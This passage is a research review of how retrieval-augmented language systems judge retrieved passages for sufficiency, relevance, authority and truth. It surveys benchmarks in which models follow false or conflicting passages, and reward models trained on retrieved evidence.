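Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, introduced sufficiency as a formal criterion. A question *Q* has sufficient context *C* if and only if

$$\exists A' : A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given the information in } C$$

"Plausible" here means that *A′* could be an answer to the question, as a place could be for a question about someone's birthplace. The definition doesn't mention the correct answer, because Joren and colleagues wanted a criterion that a running system could apply without knowing it. They explicitly allow the context to contain an incorrect answer.

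Context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it also says that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93.0% of the labels with one example in its prompt and 87.0% without one. Checking only whether the context contained the known correct answer matched 80.9% of the labels. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the 93.0% result runs from about 87% to 96%.

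Larger tests are easy to get wrong because a grader can often recognise insufficient context by superficial signs, as Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) show in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, they separated answerable questions from unrelated ones by counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage. This method scored 0.993, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were ones people had written about the same passage. On another dataset, counting the passages alone scored 0.891.

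Chen and colleagues therefore built pairs of sufficient and insufficient contexts with fewer such clues, for instance by replacing a necessary passage with a related one. They scored each grader by how often it rated the sufficient context higher, counting ties as half. Their method, RINSE, combines three checks: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient together. RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets, compared with 0.784 for a frontier model and 0.746 for Self-RAG. Some clues remained, because a classifier that wasn't given the question still scored 0.743 on one dataset, even after Chen and colleagues had added 20 extra passages to both contexts in each pair.

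If the frontier model answered only yes or no, its score equals its balanced accuracy. In that case, it is much less reliable on these pairs than the 93% that Joren and colleagues reported suggests, presumably because these pairs are harder.

One of the six datasets, NeoQA, consists of questions about invented news stories, so models have to rely on the passages. A grader does well on it by accepting fictional passages as sufficient. This is correct under the definition of sufficiency, but it means that a high sufficiency score is little evidence that a passage is true.

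*SURE-RAG* (2026) also judges the passages as a set, and decides whether they support a proposed answer, refute it or are insufficient to do either. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.9075 on a controlled test (macro-F1 is an average over the categories, with a maximum of 1), but the paper warns that artificial benchmarks can inflate such results.

### Combining judges of passages and answers

von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, combine judgments of passages and answers in one statistical model. It has three yes-or-no variables: *R*, whether retrieval succeeded; *A*, whether the generator abstained; and *T*, whether its answer was correct. The generator succeeds if it abstains after failed retrieval or answers correctly after successful retrieval. *R_J* and *T_J* are an LLM judge's verdicts on the retrieval and the answer, and the model is

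$$P(R, A, T, R_J, T_J) = P(R)\,P(A \mid R)\,P(T \mid R, A)\,P(R_J, T_J \mid R, A, T)$$

The last factor describes the judge's errors on both verdicts together, because the errors may be related. For example, the judge may tend to misread the same questions.

Judging the passages separately can reveal differences between generators that answer accuracy doesn't show. On Natural Questions with the same retriever, three generators answered 23.9%, 24.2% and 24.3% of questions correctly, but met the stricter definition of success in 16.4%, 41.4% and 49.6% of cases. They differed mainly in how often they abstained when retrieval had failed.

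GPT-4o-mini was not a very accurate judge of retrieval. On HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from two passages, it recognised 77% of successful retrievals but also approved 17% to 19% of failed ones. With one retriever, only 21% of retrievals had succeeded, so the expected share of approvals was

$$0.77 \times 0.21 + 0.19 \times 0.79 \approx 0.31$$

Nearly half of those approvals were wrong (0.15 of the 0.31). Some may have been reasonable, though, because retrieval counted as successful only if it found the two passages the dataset lists, and other passages can contain the same facts.

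If developers know the judge's error rates, they can work backwards from its 31% approval rate to the true rate of 21%. But extra labels from such a judge add little information. When von Däniken and colleagues added 5,000 examples labelled by the judge to 200 labelled by humans, the 95% interval for the generator's success rate narrowed only from 9.4 to 8.0 percentage points, and the average error hardly changed.

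The method separates failures of retrieval from failures of the generator, but it has no variable for whether a passage is true. If a false passage counts as a successful retrieval and the generator repeats it, the method counts the error as a generator failure.

### A false passage that passes every check

Chen and colleagues illustrate sufficiency with the question "When was Parasite's director born?" The director, Bong Joon-ho, was born in 1969. Suppose a system retrieves the passage "Bong Joon-ho, who directed *Parasite*, was born in 1959."

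The passage is relevant, and would probably get a 3 on the TREC scale because it is entirely about the question and gives an exact answer. It is useful in Self-RAG's sense because it gives the kind of information needed to answer the question. It is also sufficient, because 1959 is a plausible answer given the passage. CRAG's grader, which checks for matching names, would probably rate it highly and trigger the "Correct" outcome.

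| Retrieved context | Relevant | Useful | Sufficient | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bong directed *Parasite* and was born in 1969 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bong directed *Parasite* and was born in 1959 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bong directed *Parasite*, which won an award in 2019 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Both birth years, in separate passages | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

A system that ranked contexts by sufficiency would place the false passage in the second row above the true but incomplete one in the third. The criterion can help if the system also retrieves the true passage, as in the last row, because the context is then contradictory and therefore insufficient, and a good grader would reject it. Retrieving more passages can expose a falsehood this way, unless they all repeat it.

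A strong model might give the false passage a lower score because it has memorized the right year, just as some judges rejected answers that matched a false reference. That would be a mistake by the definitions above, and training on correct sufficiency labels would make it less likely.

### Authority of the source

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tests whether LLMs can tell how authoritative a source is. It labels 10,000 websites by PageRank, which gives a page a high score if other important pages link to it. It labels 22,000 basketball players, films and songs by how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page on each, which is really a measure of fame.

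They tested five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which graded sources one at a time, in pairs or in lists. The best result for websites came from Qwen3-32B, which saw only the domain names and scored them in pairs. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 means the same order. The best correlations were about 0.9 for players and films but only 0.53 for songs. Adding text from the web pages usually made rankings worse when the model compared several sites at once. For Qwen3-8B, which scored websites in lists, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.29.

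Yao and colleagues tested whether judging authority improves answers. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, and collected ten web documents for each. One question was whether drinking water with meals dilutes gastric juices enough to affect digestion. The Mayo Clinic says it causes no problems, while some lifestyle blogs claim it hinders digestion.

A model scored the ten documents for relevance, usefulness or authority, and the generator received only the best one, three or five. The authority filter saw only the web addresses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the generator received one document. (The results for three and five documents are identical for three of the five models, which may be a copying error.)

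| Model | No filter | Relevance | Usefulness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 63.3 |

The authority filter improved accuracy for every model, whether it passed on one, three or five documents. The relevance filter lowered accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and number of documents, although Yao and colleagues write that all the models improved with filtering. All the documents came from a search for the question, so most were probably on topic before filtering. A blog post devoted to a myth may also fit a question about that myth better than a hospital's general page on digestion.

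With 120 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 9 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gain for all five models. The choice of material is a bigger limitation. The researchers deliberately mixed sites with high and low PageRank, on subjects where obscure sites often give plausible wrong answers, so authority had a good chance of helping. It would not help in a company's internal index, where all the documents have the same source. PageRank can also undervalue experts. Yao and colleagues give the example of a respected academic blog that has a lower score than a news aggregator but covers its subject with more expertise.

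Authority in this sense is a property of the publisher, so a BBC article from 2006 gets the same score as one from this morning. In the bird flu case, an authority filter could easily have ranked the outdated article above a correct one from a smaller site.

### Factual accuracy

None of these graders learned from labels for whether a passage is true. Making such labels would require checking each passage against outside evidence, as Ma and colleagues' annotators did for answers. The experiments on whether a standard is still in force test one narrow kind of accuracy.

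The closest evidence on accuracy in general comes from Kumar and colleagues, who tested judges with and without a source document. A grader that has only a passage and its own parametric knowledge is in much the same position as a judge without the source. The three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) flagged 73% to 80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong without the source, and 25% to 57% with it. On the 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the share of supported claims they flagged fell from 43% to 15% when they had the document.

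A filter with this error rate would discard far too many true passages. Balanced accuracy without the document was about 0.58, so a judge that flags 43% of correct claims must catch about 59% of the incorrect ones. If 50 of 1,000 passages were false, it would flag about 30 of them and 409 of the true ones, or roughly 14 true passages for every false one.

When Kumar and colleagues had the judge without a source also check the text for internal contradictions, false alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of errors caught fell from 65% to 30%. The check would not help with the passage about Bong Joon-ho, which does not contradict itself.

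These figures may be too pessimistic for retrieved passages. The judges were checking claims and answers against particular documents, many of which they had probably never seen, and a claim can be true even if its document doesn't support it. A grader would probably do much better on well-known facts like the height of Ben Nevis, but users mostly need retrieval for facts the model doesn't already know.

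## How answering models treat false and conflicting passages

A generator also implicitly judges its passages, because it has to repeat what they say, answer differently or abstain. Generators, including current models, often repeat a false passage even when they would have answered correctly without it. The rate depends a good deal on the prompt. Many RAG systems tell the generator to answer only from the retrieved context, and a generator that follows this instruction can't correct a false passage even if it could have answered correctly without retrieval. Most of the evidence comes from tests with passages that researchers falsified on purpose. Flat contradictions seem to be less common in ordinary search results, where one-sided and outdated text can also mislead a model.

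### Confidence and the size of the error

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the answer. They then altered the answers in the passages, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and changing names and places to three different degrees. For example, Bob Green could become Rob Greene, the invented Bilgorn Grevalle or the absurd Blob Lawnface.

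One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It kept that answer when the passage gave the dose as 3, 12 or 300 mg, but adopted the passage's figure when it was 30 or 45 mg. It had no way to tell the correction from the moderate error.

The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer, in percent.

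| Model | Passage false, model's own answer right | Passage true, model's own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 84.1 |

Both columns matter because a model that ignored every passage would score a perfect zero in the first. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o accepted true corrections equally often, but GPT-4o accepted about twice as many falsehoods.

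Models were less likely to follow a passage if the altered value was far from their own answer or if they were confident in that answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the words of its answer when it had no passage. For each 10-point rise in confidence, the chance of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. This is the right direction, but the effect is small. By Bayes' rule, a model should prefer its own answer once its confidence exceeds the passage's reliability, but even the steepest slope lowers the chance of following the passage by only 45 points between no confidence and certainty.

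The models could have used their confidence better. Wu and colleagues had each model answer with and without the passage, ranked each answer's probability among answers of the same kind, and kept the higher-ranked one. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The model followed false passages about a third as often as before, but kept its own wrong answers four times as often.

More recent results cast doubt on whether a model's confidence in a fact affects how it treats a conflicting passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models followed a single conflicting passage about 97% to 100% of the time when they were unsure of the fact and 94% to 99% of the time when they were sure. These results may differ from earlier ones because of how the false passages were written. Swapping a name in a passage can create inconsistencies that reveal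 the error, which a fluent passage written around the false answer avoids.

Adding passages can help or hurt. When Wu and colleagues added four documents on similar subjects, GPT-4o followed the false document 38% of the time, down from 58%. But in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 declined steadily as the share of misleading passages rose.

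### Stating both answers before choosing

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) use the term context compliance in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* for cases in which the retrieved context determines the answer even though it conflicts with what the model learned in training. They tested 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, with the misconception as the only passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 15.0% correctly with an ordinary RAG prompt. They did not test the model on the same questions without a passage, so it is unclear how many of its wrong answers would otherwise have been correct.

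Their remedy is a single prompt that takes the model through five steps. If the question is whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the passage says it does, a successful run would go like this:

1. State the answer that the passage implies: yes.
2. State the answer from the model's own knowledge: no.
3. Compare the two: they conflict.
4. Find the statement in the passage that causes the conflict, and check it against established science or history: there is no good evidence that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis.
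5. Give the more reliable answer: no.

Accuracy on the misconceptions rose to 62.0%. Chen, Qian and colleagues also tested the method on 2,250 questions with contexts that Gemini itself had altered in four ways. They compared it with the ordinary prompt and with a "conflict-aware" prompt that told the model to prefer well-established facts when the context contradicted them. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

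| Alteration | No context | Ordinary prompt | Conflict-aware prompt | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | 43.7 | 58.4 | 79.3 | 88.0 |
| Logical contradiction | 40.7 | 56.0 | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Shifted date | 50.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| Distracting evidence | 44.4 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 69.9 |

Telling the model that the context might be wrong accounts for 21 of the 30 points gained on swapped names, and the five steps add the other 9. The content of the steps matters. Average accuracy over the four alterations fell from 78.1% to 65.1% without the fourth step, and was only 40.1% with five empty steps, such as restating the question.

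The first column makes it unclear what the test measures. Gemini answered 43.7% of the name questions correctly without any context and 88.0% with a falsified context and the five steps, so it can't have recalled the extra answers. Chen, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that many alterations left other evidence for the true answer in the text, and that their scoring may have credited hedged answers. Some of the gain therefore comes from noticing that a context contradicts itself, which doesn't help when the whole passage is consistently wrong.

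Shifted dates are closest to the bird flu case, and for them the gain over the ordinary prompt is within the margin of error. The fourth step may be the wrong test, because a 2006 report that a vaccine trial is under way violates neither science nor history.

The method also made the model too suspicious. With unaltered contexts, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.2%. If *f* is the share of questions with a falsified context, the five steps improve overall accuracy only when the gain on those questions exceeds the loss on the rest:

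$$(78.1 - 63.0)\,f > (84.9 - 67.2)\,(1 - f)$$

This requires *f* to exceed about 54%, and an index with that high an *f* would need replacing anyway. A system could run the steps only when it detects a possible conflict, but the detector that Chen, Qian and colleagues tried did only one point better than choosing questions at random.

It is also uncertain whether the written steps cause the change in the answer. The model states its "own" answer in the second step, after it has been given the passage, so the passage may have influenced that answer. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the context, Gemini's accuracy fell to 28.0%. The accuracy of three Claude models hardly changed, although the method had improved their answers too, by 2 to 5 points.

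### Prompts that forbid other knowledge

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a small Llama 3.1 model with a stricter prompt, instructing it to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to say "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient. The model answered correctly 77.6% of the time when given three unaltered retrieved passages, and 83.7% of the time when given no passages and told to use its own knowledge. It abstained in all 147 runs when given three true but off-topic passages.

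The abstentions follow the prompt's instructions. When asked what team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered the San Francisco 49ers without any context, but "Not enough information" when the retrieved passages did not cover the subject. The prompt allows the model only to give the context's answer or to abstain. If a false passage answers the question, the context does contain enough information, so a model that follows the prompt repeats the falsehood. It cannot reply that the passage is wrong, because that would require knowledge the prompt excludes.

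Fasolino points out that the comparison between 83.7% and 77.6% is not strictly matched. The run without passages necessarily used a different instruction, so the six-point gap reflects both the missing context and the change in wording. The test also used only 37 distinct questions, mostly about famous subjects that the model knew well. Retrieval would probably have looked far more useful on obscure subjects.

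Fasolino then falsified zero, one, two or all three of the passages. Among the runs that were correct with clean passages, the share that became incorrect rose from 0.4% with no altered passages to 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. Most of these incorrect answers did not repeat the falsehood. With three altered passages, 62.9% of all answers declined to commit, and only 15.2% contained a planted value. Declining did not mean that the model had detected the false passage, because 57.6% of the answers that repeated a planted value also said the information was insufficient. A developer who treated abstention as a sign of a false passage would mistake failed retrieval for falsehood and still miss some false passages.

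In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two prompts on 15 systems, using the same questions and passages. The strict prompt made the documents the main source of truth even if they looked mistaken, and the soft one let the model's prior knowledge override them. Their misleading rate is the share of questions that a model answered correctly without documents but got wrong, in the way the altered passage suggested, after reading it. The table shows their average results on TriviaQA, in percent.

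| Systems | Misleading rate, strict | Misleading rate, soft | Accuracy with true passages, strict | Accuracy with true passages, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3 | 8.3 | 91.0 | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9 | 5.9 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Seven commercial and other large models, average | 21.9 | 9.8 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, average | 37.0 | 24.5 | 79.0 | 78.5 |
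| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning, average | 48.0 | 37.6 | 83.2 | 83.3 |

The strict instruction more than doubled the misleading rate of the large models and did not improve their accuracy with true passages. Across all 15 systems and three question sets, it raised the rate by 10.9 to 13.5 points. Strong models can answer most of these trivia questions unaided, so the soft instruction had little chance to do harm. On questions about a company's internal rules, letting a model override the documents could do a good deal of harm. In a separate check on two small models, Zhou and colleagues found no clear benefit from the strict instruction on questions the models had initially answered wrong.

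Many tests of whether a model resists false context therefore measure the effect of its instructions as much as its judgment. A model that scores badly when its prompt tells it to stick to the context may still be able to recognise the falsehood. The same is true of an LLM judge whose prompt defines the context as the standard.

### Permission to abstain

Developers often instruct models to abstain, hoping this will also protect users from bad passages. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested this on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When none of the five passages contained an answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When one of the five gave a wrong answer, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first lowered the answer rate only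 to 37.8%.

The models were told to abstain if the context lacked enough information, but a false passage can contain enough information to answer the question. These small models also knew little that could contradict the false passages. Without any context, they answered only 12% of the questions correctly, so their failures reflect missing knowledge more than ignored knowledge.

Setiawan also had the models answer each question a second time without passages, and abstain if they were confident in the second answer and it disagreed with the first. They then answered only 13.3% of the questions that came with a false passage. But they also refused about half of the questions they could answer correctly from good passages. This check works poorly when a model knows too little to answer without passages.

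### Plausible falsehoods and current models

Frontier models know much more, but that doesn't reliably protect them from false passages. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) picked 86 advanced questions in health, psychology and economics that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models all answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer. The five models adopted the document's answer in most cases. Across these questions and two older question sets, the models told the user that the document conflicted with what they knew in only about a third of their responses.

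One of the older sets, FaithEval, contains absurd claims, which the models mostly resisted. The judges that rejected absurd references but accepted plausible ones showed the same pattern. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as drafting a health leaflet. As the falsehoods became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged a problem fell from nearly all to about a quarter. The models supplied the plausibility ratings, so this may partly mean that they flag what they find odd. The drop is still a problem for users, who most need warnings about errors they wouldn't notice.

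The conflict sometimes appeared in the reasoning of Gemini and the open models but not in their replies. Luo and colleagues also saw models rate a document as fully plausible when asked directly, but object to it when asked to use it. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens, but if it is common, a separate grading step could miss falsehoods that the generator would have caught.

When the facts are new to the model, it has to compare sources. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built collections of articles about invented people and events, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly when searching these collections, but only 18.2% when one false article appeared at the top of its first search. The true articles were still available, and several of them usually contradicted the false one, but the models rarely searched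 further. Someone who plants false material may therefore not need to outnumber the accurate sources. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may search more thoroughly.

### Passages from real searches

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of artificial material with real search results. Its dataset, DRUID, pairs 1,329 claims that fact-checkers had investigated with 5,490 passages, most of them from Google and Bing. Human annotators marked whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient to decide.

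Half of the automatically retrieved passages in DRUID took no clear position or were insufficient, whereas the two artificial datasets contain only passages that clearly support or refute a claim. Direct conflicts with the model's own verdict were also less frequent in DRUID. Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with 58% of its supporting passages, compared with 97% in CounterFact, which inserts false facts into short templates. In ConflictQA, whose passages are longer and more natural, the model disagreed with 71% of the refuting passages. The 58% rate is still high, but fact-checkers choose claims that sound doubtful, so everyday questions would probably produce fewer conflicts.

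To measure how far a passage moves a model, Hagström and colleagues compare the probability of each verdict (true, false or none) without the passage, *p_0*, and with it, *p_1*:

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0} & \text{if } p_1 \ge p_0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{p_1 - p_0}{p_0} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Dividing by the available distance makes changes comparable. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 covers half that distance, so it counts as 0.5. The final score averages Δ over the three verdicts, after reversing its sign for the two that the passage does not favour. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model moved away from the verdict the passage favours.

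Negative scores were common for refuting passages in the artificial datasets but rare in DRUID. The resistance to contrary evidence that researchers have found in some models may therefore be partly a reaction to artificial text. No single feature of a real passage, such as its length or its overlap with the claim, predicted its influence well. Passages from fact-checking sites had more influence when they refuted a claim, perhaps because they address it directly. The study covers only two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, and its score is higher when a model follows a passage, whether or not the passage is true.

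Retrieval from a good source does much less harm than tests with altered passages suggest. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on 1,500 questions with passages from Wikipedia. Every model answered at least as well with retrieval as without it in more than 80% of cases, and GPT-4o and o3-mini did so in more than 90%.

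These figures somewhat overstate the models' robustness, because an answer that was already wrong can't get worse. If a model answers half the questions correctly on its own and scores 90% on this measure, it loses a fifth of the answers it had right. Larger models sometimes scored lower because they had more correct answers to lose. Showing a model its own draft answer next to the passages made it more robust, but limited how much it could gain from retrieval. Both Wu and colleagues and Chen, Qian and colleagues found the same trade-off with quite different methods.

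### Misleading passages that nobody altered

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked at a much less reliable source, Reddit, in *Worse than Zero-shot?*. Their benchmark, RAGuard, has 16,331 Reddit documents and 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for five of the eight models.

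| Model | No documents | One retrieved | Five retrieved | Misleading documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |

All eight models did worse with retrieved documents than without, even though the prompts warned that the context might be unrelated or wrong. The loss was tiny for some models, and the test retrieved documents only from Reddit, which few developers would do for a fact-checker. CRAG, which grades documents for relevance and searches the web, did not help. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 50.6% without documents to 37.2% with CRAG.

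The last column needs more caution because the low accuracy on misleading documents is partly a result of how they were chosen. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each claim using one document, and labelled the document misleading if GPT-4's verdict was wrong. GPT-4 would have misjudged some of the claims without any document, so the label probably reflects difficult claims as well as deceptive text. Two other models mostly agreed with GPT-4's labels, which shows that the models share weaknesses but doesn't establish that the documents are false.

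Many of these passages aren't simply false. In one published example, a post says that something is less likely, and the model mistakes this opinion for evidence against the claim. In another, the model sees a conflict between a claim about 2010 and a document about the start of the Covid pandemic, although the two are compatible because they concern different times. The bird flu case involves this second error.

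People handled this material better than the models did. On a sample of 64 items, two annotators with doctoral-level training in related fields were consistently accurate with or without the documents, and two with only basic political knowledge improved when they had them. The models got worse with the documents on the same items. Four people and 64 items are too few to establish the size of the gap, but the results do show that the documents weren't hopelessly misleading.

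### What artificial conflicts exaggerate and miss

Tests that use falsified passages make conflict look more frequent and clear-cut than it usually is. A typical test gives the model one passage, which contradicts a well-known fact and leaves out the true answer. In an ordinary search, the model is more likely to receive several passages, some of which don't answer the question. The failure rates from *ClashEval* and similar tests therefore don't measure how often a deployed system misleads its users, as Wu and colleagues caution.

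Artificial tests can also overstate how well models handle false passages. When a test creates a false passage by replacing a detail, an absurd replacement is easy to reject, and a name that no longer fits the surrounding text gives the model a clue that a competent writer's mistake would not.

These tests mostly leave out text that misleads without containing a false sentence, through selective framing, missing context or an old date. Checking each statement against memory, as the five-step method does, would find nothing wrong with such text. The model has to check whether the passage answers the question for the relevant date, and whether anything important is missing.

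Researchers don't control what real passages contain, so when a model fails, they often can't tell whether it relied on a bad source, misread a good one or lacked the knowledge to answer. DRUID's annotators recorded what each passage says about a claim, and RAGuard records whether the claim is true and how GPT-4 responded to the passage. Neither dataset records whether the passage itself is accurate. Fact-checkers could add that label to DRUID's passages, and researchers could then run each model with no passage, with a strict prompt and with a soft one. That would show how often models follow false passages from a real search, and how much of this comes from following the prompt's instructions.

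## Training reward models on retrieved evidence

Some researchers have trained reward models on answers together with the retrieved passages. With about 4,000 such examples, a model becomes much better at checking an answer against its passages and at recognising a justified refusal, but it doesn't learn to detect false passages. In one test, models trained this way chose the true answer less often with the passages than without them. Another team trained a reward model on sentences that people had labelled as true or false after researching them on the web, but the model still missed about 70% of the incorrect sentences.

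A faithfulness label favours the retrieved passage whenever it conflicts with the model's memory. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues against always trusting either the context or memory, because both policies choose a source before the question is known. Its opening examples are two answers that accurately repeated what a search had returned. One source was a forum joke and the other a piece of satire, and in both cases the model's own knowledge was more accurate.

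A different weakness of rewarding only correct final answers is that an agent's reasoning may not be faithful to what it retrieved. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) measured this faithfulness in three search agents trained with such rewards, and the best score on HotpotQA was only 0.586. One agent, DeSA, answered about as accurately as the others but was less faithful on almost every measure.

### Turning question-answering data into preference pairs

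Coman and colleagues built their training set, RAGferee, from MS MARCO, a collection of about 800,000 search questions. Each question comes with ten short passages and labels showing which ones contributed to the reference answer.

In MS MARCO, 38% of questions are labelled as having no answer. Coman and colleagues left these out as too easy and made harder ones. They tried to match each passage's web address to a full document in a separate collection of about 10 million. If a passage that contributed to the answer had no match, they relabelled the question as unanswerable. For example, if the answer to a question about a drug's dose came from one leaflet missing from the collection, the right response would now be to abstain, even though the context might still include several pages about the drug. Some of these questions are probably still answerable, because another page can contain the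 same fact.

Fifteen open models then used the documents to answer a sample of 50,000 questions, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled the answers. For an answerable question, the preferred answer addresses the question and agrees with the documents. The rejected one either doesn't address the question or makes claims that the documents don't support, perhaps because the generator used its parametric knowledge. For an unanswerable question, the preferred answer abstains and the rejected one doesn't. DeepSeek-V3's "factuality" label records whether an answer agrees with the retrieved context, not whether it is true.

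Coman and colleagues ended up with 5,000 pairs, a tenth of them for unanswerable questions, and used 4,000 for training. They also balanced how often each generator supplied the preferred and the rejected answer. Otherwise the reward model could have learned to recognise the better generators, a possible shortcut in the Ben Nevis example.

The table compares the largest RAGferee model with the best earlier discriminative model on ContextualJudgeBench, the benchmark that treats every passage as true. The figures are percentages, and guessing gives 50%.

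| Split | Skywork-Gemma-27B | RAGferee 24B | RAGferee 24B, trained without passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable | 88.8 | 92.4 | 76.0 |
| Refusal, unanswerable | 23.2 | 81.6 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 76.8 | 87.2 | 72.8 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 61.2 | 75.6 | 64.0 |
| Completeness, questions | 64.4 | 65.6 | 60.4 |
| Completeness, summaries | 69.7 | 65.3 | 67.7 |
| Conciseness, questions | 43.5 | 76.5 | 59.6 |
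| Conciseness, summaries | 49.6 | 57.0 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 59.7 | 75.2 | 56.9 |

(A second table in the paper gives the overall score as 75.5.) Nearly three quarters of the 15.5-point gain comes from two splits, justified refusals and concise answers to questions. Training on only 500 pairs was enough to beat most of the earlier discriminative models, and performance peaked at 4,000 pairs.

Four RAGferee models trained without the passages scored only 52.3% to 56.9%. The missing passages may not explain the whole difference from the models trained with them, because Coman and colleagues also dropped the agreement label when they chose the pairs for these four. But the sharp drop on unanswerable questions makes sense. Without the passages, a model has no basis for judging whether a refusal is justified, and it learns to prefer answers because nine in ten training pairs rank a substantive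 answer as the better response.

One pair from the benchmark shows what the trained model rewards. The question is what mTOR stands for, and the passage is about the hormone ghrelin and never mentions mTOR. The rejected answer admits this, then correctly gives "mechanistic Target of Rapamycin". The RAGferee model chose the refusal, and Skywork-Gemma-27B chose the substantive answer. (Oddly, the refusal also mentions the mechanistic target of rapamycin, while explaining what information is missing.)

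### The same models with false passages

These results show that the RAGferee models use the passages. A perfect faithfulness scorer treats true and false passages alike, so the results don't show whether the models can detect false ones.

The conflict pairs in RAG-RewardBench are a more direct test. In these pairs, some documents are false and the better answer is the true one. Coman and colleagues ran eight reward models on the benchmark twice, first with the documents and then without them. The table gives the percentage of conflict pairs on which each model chose the true answer.

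| Reward model | Documents shown | Documents hidden |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 54.9 | 58.7 |
| InternLM2-20B | 60.9 | 65.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 79.9 | 77.2 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| RAGferee 7B | 37.0 | 67.4 |
| RAGferee 12B | 43.5 | 65.8 |
| RAGferee 14B | 43.5 | 72.3 |
| RAGferee 24B | 48.4 | 70.1 |

The four general reward models did about as well without the documents as with them. Their success on these pairs therefore owes little to weighing evidence. They may remember the facts, or they may recognise the better answer by its style. (Some of the scores with documents are well above those that Jin and colleagues published for the same models, perhaps because the prompts differed.)

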